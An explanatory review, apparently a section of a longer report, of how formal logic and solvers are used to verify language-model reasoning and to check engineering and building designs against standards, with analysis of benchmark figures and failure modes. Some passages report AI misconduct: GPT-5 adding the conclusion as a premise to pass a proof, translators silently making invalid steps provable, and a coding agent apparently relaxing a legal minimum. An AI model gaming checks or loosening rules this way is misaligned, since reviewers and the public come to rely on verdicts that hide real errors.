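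If the drawings show a slab that grips the flange, the language model can attribute the premise to them. If the documents state that the flange is free to move, Z3 reports a contradiction. If they don't say whether it is restrained, the model might offer "floor beams normally carry slabs" as common sense, and the result again depends on the judge. It would be worse if the false premise remained alongside the full rule, because Z3 would then derive that the flange is restrained. Both can hold for this beam only if it is.

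In VeryTrace's notation, the same rationale might read:

COMPUTE moment = load × span² / 8, giving 90

COMPUTE resistance = modulus × yield / 1000, giving 110

DEDUCE if the moment is at most the resistance, the beam passes in bending; it is; therefore the beam passes in bending

CONCLUDE the beam conforms

The buckling clause would enter as a constraint on the final state:

restrained or moment ≤ chi × resistance

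If the context sets "restrained" to false and "chi" to 0.6, the constraint is false and the program rejects the trace, even though no step mentions buckling. Having two stages helps here, because a rationale that ignores the clause can't remove it from the context. But if the problem doesn't state the clause, as when a user asks only for a check "to Eurocode 3", the language model has to recall the right one. It might, since the instructions for the first stage call for implicit assumptions, but neither paper tests this.

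A rationale could also include the words "assuming that the slab restrains the flange". The second stage would copy these words into the context, and the judge would then compare the assumption with a context that already contained it.

### Test results

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three datasets: ProofWriter (small sets of invented facts and rules), BioASQ (questions to answer from biomedical abstracts), and LegalBench-SARA (questions about tax law). They compared it with an earlier theorem-prover method called Explanation-Refiner, a direct translation of the reasoning into Z3's notation, and VeriCoT without generated premises.

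| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that pass: Explanation-Refiner | 14.8% | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Traces that pass: direct translation | 10.0% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Traces that pass: VeriCoT without generated premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Traces that pass: VeriCoT | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among traces that pass VeriCoT | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among all traces | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

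Nearly all of VeriCoT's passes depend on the generated premises. A checker that accepted everything would have a 100% pass rate, so the last two rows matter more than the pass rate. On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. On BioASQ, only about 86 traces passed, and their answers were correct 3 percentage points more often than the answers overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

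A failure is even less informative to a reviewer. The figures imply that about 80% of the rejected BioASQ traces and 79% of the rejected tax-law traces had correct answers. Some of these traces may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which VeriCoT is meant to catch. The number is unknown because the paper compares VeriCoT's verdicts with the final answers and has no expert labels for the steps.

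When the model revised its reasoning using VeriCoT's error reports and the judge's comments, the pass rates rose to 60.6%, 36.9% and 23.0%. Accuracy changed little, falling 2.1 points on ProofWriter and 0.9 on BioASQ and rising 1.0 on tax law. The revisions made the reasoning easier to verify but did not make the answers more reliable. Training on traces that had passed was more useful. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 51.1% on ProofWriter after this training, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen traces.

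Zhong and colleagues measured how much VeryTrace improved a model's answers. They used 30 problems from the American mathematics competition AIME 2025, 300 tasks in which a robot crosses a grid, and questions from CLUTRR about how characters in short stories are related. They compared VeryTrace with Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to check its own draft, and Natural Program, in which it writes deductive steps and checks them against the premises. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which did both the reasoning and the checking in this comparison.

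| Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Natural Program | 83.3% | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The planning result is the most convincing. The gain on AIME was two problems, and on CLUTRR VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification. Weaker models often gained more, but VeryTrace used the stronger Qwen model to check their work, which may explain some of the improvement.

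With the two stages merged, the system solved one fewer AIME problem, and its success rate on 150 easier planning tasks fell from 94.7% to 88.4%. Its accuracy on CLUTRR rose slightly, from 69.3% to 70.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that separate extraction helps when a problem has explicit constraints and adds noise when it has few. Design standards contain many explicit constraints, so on this evidence it makes sense to keep the stages separate when checking against them.

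In another test, when an LLM judge replaced the program's checks, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning tasks, but changed little on the smallest ones. How much a program can check varies a lot with the subject. Recomputed COMPUTE steps made up 80.7% of the step checks on AIME and 2.8% on CLUTRR. A program could probably check much of a rationale about bending moments, as on AIME, but little of one about "adequate" durability, as on CLUTRR.

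Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier by itself on school mathematics problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark of written solutions in which people have marked the errors. The verifier accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

### Errors in translation

A pass means that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises or, in VeryTrace, that the program and the judge found no fault with the translated steps. A pass doesn't show that the translation is right. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee the correctness of the original reasoning or of the premises.

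Some translation errors are trivial. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions a model that translates the same relation as "like" in one place and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as two unrelated relations. A model can also drop a "for all" or invent a premise. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a study of proofs about computer programs, a manual review found that 90 of 108 translated steps were correct. If errors at that rate were independent, all the steps in a ten-step trace would be translated correctly about one time in six.

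A bad translation can make a sound step fail or, more dangerously, make a flawed step pass. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *FaithformBench*. They altered valid mathematical steps to make them invalid, had eight systems translate both versions, and tried to prove or refute the translations. The four systems trained specifically for translation often turned invalid steps into provable statements.

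In one example, a problem contained the equation 3ˣ = 5. The translator correctly treated x as a real number in the original step but declared it a whole number in the altered step. No whole number satisfies the equation, and anything can be proved from an impossible premise, so the invalid step became provable. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made such corrections much less often. A translator that silently corrected a wrong inequality in a buckling check would hide the error that the reviewer needed to find.

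Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate VeryTrace's translations from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the verifier reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it didn't. They call the gap modest but take it as a sign that better translation makes verification more reliable. The gap is too small for a reviewer to use these ratings to decide which verdicts to trust.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates the reasoning into Prolog, a logic programming language, once directly and once after restating each step more strictly. If the two translations conflict, or if a failure disappears after a small rewording that fits the text, SymDiag attributes the problem to the translation rather than the reasoning. Over three rounds of this auditing, translation errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero, and the pass rate rose from 53.4% to 81.4%.

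However, the translation errors in that count are failures of Prolog syntax. They don't include translations that run but mean the wrong thing, and two translations by the same model may share a misreading. Both would also leave out the beam's flange if the rationale didn't mention it. On 240 traces with human-checked labels, SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This was better than the rival methods but still leaves many wrong verdicts.

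Another approach is to translate less at a time. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the language model makes one small claim in a fixed format, such as that Alice's pet is a cat, and a program checks it before the model continues. SymStep solved 12 of 14 logic puzzles, and all 14 when the program also suggested what to work out next. Logic-LM, which has the model translate a whole puzzle into code for Z3 at once, solved none. On a subset of six puzzles, suggestions alone solved everything, while checking alone solved 72%, so much of the improvement comes from the suggestions.

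SymStep's program also applies a weaker test than Z3 does in VeriCoT. It checks only that a claim is consistent with the accepted ones, not that it follows from the clues. As Usmanova and colleagues point out, a made-up claim can pass if it contradicts nothing. For example, "The flange is restrained" would pass if the documents didn't mention the floor.

### False premises and lenient judges

Two examples in *VERICOT* show how a trace can pass with questionable premises. The first is about whether a section of US tax law applies to Bob, whom Alice paid for agricultural labour. The original reasoning included a remark that there might be jurisdictional implications. VeriCoT couldn't translate "might", so the step failed. The model deleted the remark, and the revised trace passed.

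It passed by relying on a premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. In the source text, the section only "applies to agricultural labor", and VeriCoT attributed the broader premise to common sense. What a tax law covers is a legal question that should be answered from the law. The equivalent in a design rationale would be to delete "provided that the slab is in place" because the checker couldn't handle it.

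The second example concerns connexin hemichannels, protein channels in cell membranes, and whether they can deliver drugs. The first version of the reasoning failed because the channels admitted only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and the drug molecules were heavier. The revised version passed, but its premises still included all of these:

- Connexin hemichannels admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons.
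- Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels.
- Cx43 channels admit macromolecules.
- Macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

The last step states that a Cx43 channel exists, so these statements can all be true only if there are no macromolecules. Z3 finds no contradiction because a rule about macromolecules is trivially true when there aren't any. A simple safeguard would be to state that at least one macromolecule exists, which would let Z3 find the conflict. A checker for beams would need the same precaution, because otherwise it would accept any conclusion about beams that rests on premises no real beam could satisfy.

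An LLM judge rated 83.9% of VeriCoT's common-sense premises on tax law as acceptable, and 93.5% of the premises drawn from the source text as grounded in it. Feng and colleagues regard these as good results, and argue that users only need to assess the premises VeriCoT lists instead of hunting for hidden ones. This helps because an engineer who sees "floor beams normally carry slabs" on the list can object to it. But the list contains only the premises used to reach the conclusion. If one of them is "a beam that passes in bending conforms", the engineer still has to remember that the beam could also fail by buckling.

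Judges can also miss translation errors. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave two models 303 logic problems. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the LLM judge didn't flag the error. The researchers found no systematic cheating when a model translated and proved in a single pass. When they separated the two tasks and told the models to keep the first translation fixed, GPT-5 added premises during the proof in 107 cases. In most of the cases they analysed, the added premise was the conclusion to be proved.

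A program can find such additions by comparing the two versions. VeryTrace could use the same comparison to list every assumption that the second stage took from the reasoning, so that an engineer could review those first. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that many DEDUCE steps depend on an LLM judge, whose verdict may vary between runs, and they plan to check more of these steps with SMT solvers and theorem provers. Fewer steps would then depend on the judge, but someone would still have to give the solver the right clauses.

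## Translating a rule document into logic (Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks)

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), translates a rule document into logic before anyone submits a statement to check. Experts can correct the translation before the service uses it, whereas VeriCoT finds premises afresh for each piece of reasoning. An, Bayless and colleagues describe and test the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They built it mainly for companies whose chatbots answer questions about policies, such as an airline's refund rules.

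### From a document to rules

The first half of the system, the Policy Model Creator, splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic, and writes variables and rules for them. Each variable has a name, a type (such as true-or-false or a decimal number) and a description in plain words. In a policy on park admission, one of the rules is:

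isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

If the logic is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. A program then combines the passages and merges variables whose wording is similar enough, so two passages about the admission fee share one variable.

To help experts check the translated rules, a program lists unused variables and contradictory rules. The experts can read the rules in logic or in English. The English is generated from fixed templates, which avoids the risk of a language model rewording a rule wrongly. Experts can also write test questions and answers with the verdicts they expect. A solver can generate further test cases directly from the rules. These cases involve no translation of a question or answer, so if an expert disagrees with a result, the fault lies in the rules.

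The system also produces a fidelity report, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes as a way for experts to review rules without knowing formal logic. The report links each rule to numbered lines of the source document and scores the rules from 0 to 1 for coverage and accuracy. The links are probably more useful than the scores, since rules with a coverage score of 0.98 could still be missing an exception.

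### The seven findings

The second half, the Answer Verifier, takes a question and its answer. In the standard setting, three language models each translate them into premises and a conclusion, using the variables from the document. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so differently written formulas can still agree. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the same claim, and by default all three must. The solver then tests the claim against the rules, and the system returns one of seven findings:

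| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translations | The models can't express the text in the document's variables |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion |
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion |
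| Satisfiable | The conclusion is possible but doesn't follow |

A Valid finding covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system might find the statement Valid. It would probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but a reviewer who looked only at the verdict would miss that omission. The same could happen with the 6 m beam if the rules had no variable for whether its top flange can move sideways.

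### The park-admission example

The park's policy has these rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount. Any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $3 for five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

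A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough money. Without credits, she would pay:

$37.50 × 0.60 + $10 = $32.50

$32.50 × 1.10 = $35.75

This is 35 cents too much. With credits, the smaller discount raises the fee:

$37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125

But 15 credits cover $15 of the fee and cost only $9, which leaves $23.125 to pay in cash:

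($9 + $23.125) × 1.10 = $35.3375

She can enter with six cents to spare. Ten credits would not be enough, and twenty would exceed half the fee. The system returns a finding of Satisfiable with two scenarios. In one she buys no credits and can't enter, and in the other she buys 15 and can.

An and colleagues gave the same problem to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025. Both accepted the chatbot's answer. They correctly calculated $35.75, then dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, without working out the price. A solver helps here because it searches every case the rules allow.

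The counterexample depends on the system's interpretation of the tax rule, which applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, she would need $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. "Final expense" fits the system's interpretation better, but an expert who vets the rules should confirm it with the park.

### What 99.4% soundness means

For their main test, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents. Many of the answers hold only under certain conditions. They created false or incomplete answers by removing conditions, negating claims and merging contradictory conditions. The resulting test set had 377 valid statements and 186 others. They ran each statement three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no expert had vetted.

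With all three translations required to agree, the system approved 169 valid statements and 10 that were not valid. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions:

1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%

The denominator for soundness includes the 1,510 decisions in which the system approved nothing. Of the 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. The system approved only 14.9% of the valid statements. An and colleagues report this share alongside soundness because a system that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%.

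Amazon chose soundness as its measure because its customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and they want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. An engineer who has an approved rationale needs to know how likely that approval is to be wrong. Since 1 in 18 approvals is wrong, the engineer still needs to review the rationale.

The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on how many of the statements are valid. About two-thirds of the benchmark's statements were valid. If only one in ten were valid and the system made errors at the same rates, 1,000 statements would produce about 15 correct approvals and 16 wrong ones, though soundness would still be 98.4%.

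The table compares the system's settings with LLM judges that read the document and answer directly.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid statements approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Three translations, two agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
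| Three LLM judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% | 97.1% |

Requiring three matching translations instead of one removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but it also removed 148 correct ones. The judge with extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, approved almost four times as many statements as the strictest setting, and its approvals were wrong only slightly more often. Its soundness was lower mostly because it approved more statements.

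The strict setting is better at rejecting invalid statements. It approved 1.8% of them, while the judge approved 8.8%. A regulator who mainly wants to stop bad designs might accept the extra work to get that lower rate. But the 1.8% is rough, because each statement was run three times and the 10 wrong approvals may come from as few as four statements.

AWS's advertising is harder to reconcile with these results. AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the figure in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). On this benchmark, the strictest setting detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and 42.4% of its decisions were right.

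An and colleagues argue that a missing approval is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. Three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the system found valid from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses, with vetted rules. In a design review, unapproved rationales go to an engineer, so a system that approves few sound rationales saves little work.

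### Errors in the rules

To measure the effect of vetting, An and colleagues tested two versions of the rules for Ryanair's refund policy on 62 statements. With the unvetted rules, the system approved 11 of the 44 valid statements and 2 of the 18 others. After several person-hours of vetting, it approved 20 valid statements and none of the others. That is encouraging, but with only 18 such statements, a system that wrongly approved one in ten would still have about a 15% chance of approving none. The team had also used some of the tests during vetting and held back only about a third.

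A recurring error involved exceptions. An early section of the policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to board. The system had turned both sections into rules without connecting them, so the rules contradicted each other and a question about refused boarding came back as Impossible. This contradiction helped the team find the error. If the system had left out the exception, the rules would not have conflicted, and it would have rejected a correct answer as Invalid and cited the general rule as the reason.

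Some problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one. An expert has to settle this before the rule has a definite meaning.

AWS has since automated part of the repair work. Its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), describes a process that identifies changes that would make the rules pass the user's tests. The changed rules could pass those tests without matching the document, so experts should withhold some tests from the process and compare the changed rules with the document.

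Wrong rules often run without producing an error message. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes rules that a model from January 2024 translated into code. Three contained errors that were found only during work on the paper. In one, a check passed because its condition was trivially true. Newer models translate better, but a reviewer still can't rule out this kind of error just because the code runs.

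A correct verdict is also weak evidence of a correct translation. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 translations of 197 problems. In 260 of the translations, the solver gave the expected verdict even though the translation was not equivalent to the reference, for example because it reversed a comparison or omitted a requirement.

Each detection method's score is how often it ranks a correct translation above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Voting among five repeated attempts scored 0.863, and a model trained for the task scored 0.961. On a smaller set, translating the logic back into words and comparing the result with the original scored only 0.578. This casts doubt on having experts review rules by reading a model's English explanation of them.

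Automated Reasoning checks translates the statement into logic three times and compares the results, but it makes no such comparison for the rules. It checks all three translations against the same rules, so they can agree with a confidence of 1.0 even if a rule is wrong.

### When the document is an engineering standard

In *Machine-interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification*, Gjerver, Frostad and colleagues (2025) turned parts of American valve and piping standards into ontologies, which are sets of defined classes and relations that a program can reason about. Their team included engineers from the oil company Equinor and the classification society DNV. Engineers entered the content in spreadsheets, and templates converted it into logic.

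Much of the content is in **tables**. ASME B16.34, a standard for valves, has 228 pages and 106 tables. For one group of stainless steels in pressure class 150, the first three rows of a table allow 275 psi up to 100°F, 235 psi up to 200°F and 215 psi up to 300°F. In logic, with T for temperature and P for pressure, these become:

(T ≤ 100 and P ≤ 275) or (T ≤ 200 and P ≤ 235) or (T ≤ 300 and P ≤ 215)

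One of the team's test valves is designed for 13 bar (about 189 psi) at 60°C (140°F), so it meets the limit in the second row. But if the standard lets engineers interpolate between rows, the limit at 140°F would be 259 psi, and the rule would wrongly reject a valve designed for 250 psi at that temperature. Many of the steels in the table also have note numbers beside them, and a translation that copies only the names would lose any conditions in the notes.

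Automated Reasoning checks supports addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but AWS warns that exponents and irrational numbers can make the solver time out. This could affect formulas such as the reduction factor for lateral-torsional buckling, which requires a square root. An engineer could calculate the factor in another program and give the solver the result, but that calculation would then need a separate check.

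Exceptions in a standard may be many pages from the rule they modify. A human reader understands that the specific clause overrides the general one, but in logic all rules apply at once. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* therefore recommends writing each exception into the condition of the general rule. It also warns that a language model used to clean up a document before translation can drop exceptions or invent rules.

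**Defined terms** can lose their distinct meanings when a program merges variables with similar wording. Gjerver and colleagues keep maximum design pressure separate from maximum operating pressure. A program that merged the two might check a valve only against its operating pressure and ignore the higher pressure the valve has to withstand.

**Cross-references** can leave a translated rule without the values needed to apply it. *Using Large Language Models for the Interpretation of Building Regulations* (Fuchs, Witbrock and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal version of clauses from the New Zealand Building Code. One clause limits the floor area of firecells, which are parts of a building meant to contain a fire, "in accordance with Table 2.1". The formal version also refers to Table 2.1 but doesn't include a number, so a program can't apply the rule until someone has formalized the table too.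 A single valve specification can refer to as many as 20 standards and data sheets, which refer to others.

**Successive editions** of a standard can differ, so engineers need to know which edition each rule came from. Gjerver and colleagues label classes with the edition that defines them. Their example cites the 2009 edition of ASME B16.10, although they list 2017 as the current version. An engineer can see the difference from the label, but the label is an annotation, which the reasoning program ignores. Automated Reasoning checks keeps numbered, unalterable versions of the rules, and AWS recommends rerunning saved tests after an update. When a new edition changes a requirement, some of the old tests ought to fail, and an expert has to decide which ones.

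Gjerver and colleagues used a reasoning program to check the ontology for contradictions and had an experienced piping engineer review it. They then tested it with five questions about valves from two companies. Four answers were yes, and the other was no because the valve's ball had the wrong kind of mounting. This shows that parts of such standards can work as logic, but five questions are too few to estimate an error rate.

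According to an AWS case study, Amazon's logistics division also uses the service to check proposals for electric vehicle chargers against rules on matters such as cable sizes, protection ratings and electrical loads. Each review used to take an expert about eight hours and now takes minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 extracts the values from the proposals, the solver checks them, and engineers make the decisions.

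The case study's claim of "no probabilistic uncertainty" can apply only to the solver. A language model can still misread a cable size in a proposal, and the solver would then apply the rules correctly to the wrong number. AWS reports the time saved but no error rate, and Amazon is both the seller of the tool and the customer in the case study.

### Vetting once, checking many times

If a regulator had a vetted set of rules, experts would settle an ambiguous clause once and every applicant would get the same interpretation. Each Valid or Invalid finding comes with the rules that justify it, so an outsider can repeat the logical step with another program. Applicants could also run the check themselves before submitting a design.

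The initial work takes a lot of time. A system built by An and colleagues turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules. An expert who spent five minutes reading each rule would need about 122 hours, plus time to test how the rules interact. AWS advises starting with one section, since ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones. Gjerver and colleagues want the standards bodies to publish machine-interpretable versions, which would save each firm from repeating the work. It would also help with copyright, because firms that buy these standards generally can't copy them.

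An undetected error in translating a rule would affect every check that uses it. If the translation of the buckling clause left out the reduction factor, the 6 m beam's calculated ratio would be 0.82 instead of 1.36, and the system would approve the beam with a proof. It would make the same mistake for every other beam with an unrestrained flange. Engineers who work separately are less likely to all make the same mistake.

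Errors that make a rule too lenient are also less likely to be noticed. A designer will probably complain if the check rejects a sound beam, but has no reason to question a pass. The vetting should therefore include designs that experts know the check must reject, such as a slender beam with an unbraced top flange.

The danger grows when an AI system uses the verdicts to improve its designs. Luo and colleagues built the structural design system mentioned earlier, which compares its analysis with textbook solutions. When a design breaks a limit, a program reports the violation to a language model, which changes the design and tries again. Across 44 cases, this raised compliance from 56.8% to 98.6% and reduced material use by about 5.8%. If a limit were too lenient, the same loop could stop at a design that was too weak, and because it favors economical designs, it would tend to trim them toward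 the incorrect limit.

Good records would limit the damage. AWS recommends logging the rules behind each Valid finding, and the log identifies the version. If a regulator discovered the missing reduction factor, it could find and recheck every design whose approval relied on the faulty rule. But if the translation had omitted the whole buckling clause, no log would include it, and the regulator would have to recheck every beam.

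## Turning building regulations into programs that check a design (ARCHER)

Once experts have vetted a formal version of a rule, a program can apply it to any design that is in a form the program can measure. Many architects and engineers already produce such designs as building information models (BIMs), which are three-dimensional models made of labelled objects. Each door, beam or parking lot has a unique identifier, a shape, a position and a list of properties, such as a fire rating. Design software can save these models in an open format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), so one checking program can read models from many sources.

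Singapore's portal for building approvals, CORENET X, takes submissions in a version of this format, and projects have to satisfy thousands of rules. The Building and Construction Authority (BCA) wants software to do some of the checking. BCA's *Technological Enablers* explains that designers could check their own models before submitting them, and that automation would make interpretation of the code more accurate and consistent. BCA is starting with straightforward requirements, such as those about geometry.

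CORENET X's *Model Checker* describes a tool that checks whether the file is valid, whether the model contains the mandatory information, and whether the design meets selected regulations, such as those on headroom or the size of bicycle parking lots. The regulatory checks are the hardest to build because someone has to turn each rule into code, and the experts who know what a rule means often can't program. CORENET X's *About Submission Portal* lists these checks as still to come.

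In *ARCHER* (2026), Anand, Tan and colleagues from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority have AI agents write the code that checks a design. Experts explain what the rule means and provide examples of correct verdicts.

### From a regulation to a checker

For each rule, the experts write an interpretation in plain language that works like a flow chart. They also label the relevant objects in two building models, one for developing the checker and one for testing it. Every object gets one of five outcomes. The table shows how these outcomes apply to a rule requiring car parking lots to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long.

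| Outcome | Meaning | When it applies to a parking lot |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | The designer has to correct the model before the check can run | The object's type or the name of its storey is invalid |
| NA | The rule doesn't apply | The lot is on level 1 or above |
| MANUAL_CHECK | A person has to decide | Either side measures 10 m or more |
| FAIL | The design breaks the rule | The lot is too short or too narrow |
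| PASS | The design meets the rule | Both dimensions reach the minimum |

A parking lot 12 m long and 5 m wide exceeds the minimum length and width, so a simple comparison would pass it. Anand and colleagues send it to a person because a lot that size is more likely to be a mistake in the model. They also send a person any shapes that a program can't measure reliably, such as an irregular staircase.

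Three agents then produce the checker. A planner writes a coding plan, and a generator turns it into a Python program. An evaluator runs the program on the training model, compares the results with the experts' labels and reports what needs fixing. The generator revises the program, and the cycle repeats until the results match every label or the agents reach 30 rounds. If the plan seems to be at fault, the evaluator can ask for a new one, at most twice. The agents don't have access to the test model.

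The finished checker runs without a language model, so it gives the same verdict each time it reads the same file. Experts who can't program can still review the interpretation, the labels and the verdict on each object, but an engineer who can program has to inspect the code, which is hundreds of lines long and contains a lot of geometry.

### How long is a parking lot?

The interpretation gives the minimum dimensions of a parking lot but doesn't specify how to measure them. A program could read the length and width that the designer entered as properties, but these will be wrong if someone resized the lot without updating them. It could measure the lot's outline on a flat plan, but this fails if the designer drew only the painted lines and they don't enclose an area. Fitting the smallest rectangle around the lines would solve that problem, but would give the wrong dimensions for a skewed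 lot. If a column stands partly inside the lot, none of these methods gives the width that remains for a car.

The test model for this rule includes a lot on a floor that slopes at 25°. The lot is 5.05 m long when measured along the slope, so it complies. Its length on the plan is:

5.05 × cos 25° = 4.58 m

This is below 4.8 m, so a checker that measures the plan would reject a lot that meets the rule.

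The paper includes the checker that ARCHER wrote for motorcycle lots, which must be at least 1.2 m by 2.5 m, and this program does measure the plan. It would measure a 2.6 m long motorcycle lot on the same slope as 2.36 m and fail it. The unusual cases in the motorcycle test involve oddly shaped spaces around the lots rather than slopes, so a perfect score wouldn't rule out this error.

The same program allows a tolerance of 5 mm, so it would pass a lot 1.196 m wide. Some tolerance is probably sensible because digital models contain rounding errors, but the interpretation for car lots has none. If a coding agent chose the 5 mm for motorcycles, it slightly relaxed a legal minimum, which only the regulator should do.

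More detailed interpretations would remove some of this freedom, but they would have to specify things like a "minimum-area bounding box". Anand and colleagues point out that such terms mean little to many of the experts who know what the rule is for. A programmer who understands the geometry may not know the rule's purpose. Labelled examples help because an expert can mark the sloping lot as a PASS without knowing how a program should measure it, but they only help with situations that someone thought to include.

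### Ten rules and 270 test objects

Anand and colleagues tested ARCHER on ten requirements based on Singapore's codes of practice, although they also call them hypothetical. The requirements cover parking, sewers, stairs, furniture, trees, planter boxes, doors and fire escapes. The training models contain 245 labelled objects and the test models contain 270, including some deliberately awkward ones.

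They score a checker by its union accuracy:

union accuracy = objects with the same label from both / objects labelled by the checker, the expert or both

Suppose an expert labels four parking lots, and the checker labels three of them correctly but misses the fourth because a column interferes with its measurement. Its union accuracy is 3/4, or 0.75, because the measure includes the missed lot. Missed objects should count, since an object that a legal check silently skips could break the rule.

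The team compared six ways of organizing the work. In the simplest, a single agent writes the checker from the interpretation alone. Other versions let the agent run its code on the training model, show it how well the results match the labels, or add a planning step. The two most elaborate versions use the three agents. In one, a language model decides which agent works next. In the other, ARCHER, the agents work in a fixed loop. Averaged over four language models, union accuracy rose from 0.468 with the simplest version to 0.850 with ARCHER.

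| Language model | Union accuracy with ARCHER | Average cost per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.976 | $4.59 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.954 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.913 | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compressed to run on one small machine | 0.556 | $0.56 |

The DeepSeek result matters to firms that can't send confidential designs to an outside company, because they can run this model in their own cloud. GPT-5.4 Mini costs much less per token than GPT-5.5, but it used so many more tokens that it saved little money.

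Most of GPT-5.5's improvement came from access to the labels. A single GPT-5.5 agent that could see how its results compared with the labels scored 0.947, at an average cost of $1.30. The same feedback lowered DeepSeek's score from 0.663 to 0.573, and DeepSeek did well only when the work was split among several agents.

The hardest requirements involved relations between objects. The sewer rule, for example, limits the distance between connected manholes, and the checker has to determine from the shapes alone which pipes touch. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.042 on it. On the stair rule, GPT-5.5 labelled all 16 test objects correctly, including a staircase with a single handrail that runs up one side, around the landing and down the other. Writing that checker cost $24.35, more than half of GPT-5.5's total cost for all ten rules.

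These sums leave out the time experts needed to write ten interpretations and label 515 objects. That time almost certainly cost far more than the $46 spent on GPT-5.5.

### The remaining errors

GPT-5.5's checkers were perfect on six of the ten requirements, and their scores on the other four imply one disagreement with the experts on each. That is impressive for programs that no person wrote, but a regulator would need to know how the checkers judged those four objects, because union accuracy counts every disagreement equally. Passing a door that is too low may let an illegal door be built, which is more serious than having a person spend a few minutes reviewing a door that complies.

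A faulty program repeats its errors, as a faulty translated rule does. A checker that measures the plan will make the same mistake on every sloping floor, and designers are less likely to report wrong passes than wrong rejections.

The scores are probably somewhat optimistic for another reason. Each is for the best version of the checker from a run, and the paper's formula selects that version by its agreement with the test labels. An authority using ARCHER for a new rule would have to choose a version without knowing those results. However, the awkward cases make the test models harder than many real buildings, which would lower the scores.

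ARCHER also treats each rule separately. Widening a row of parking lots to satisfy one checker might make the aisle too narrow for another. Running all the checkers again would reveal this conflict, but not a contradiction or dependency between the rules themselves.

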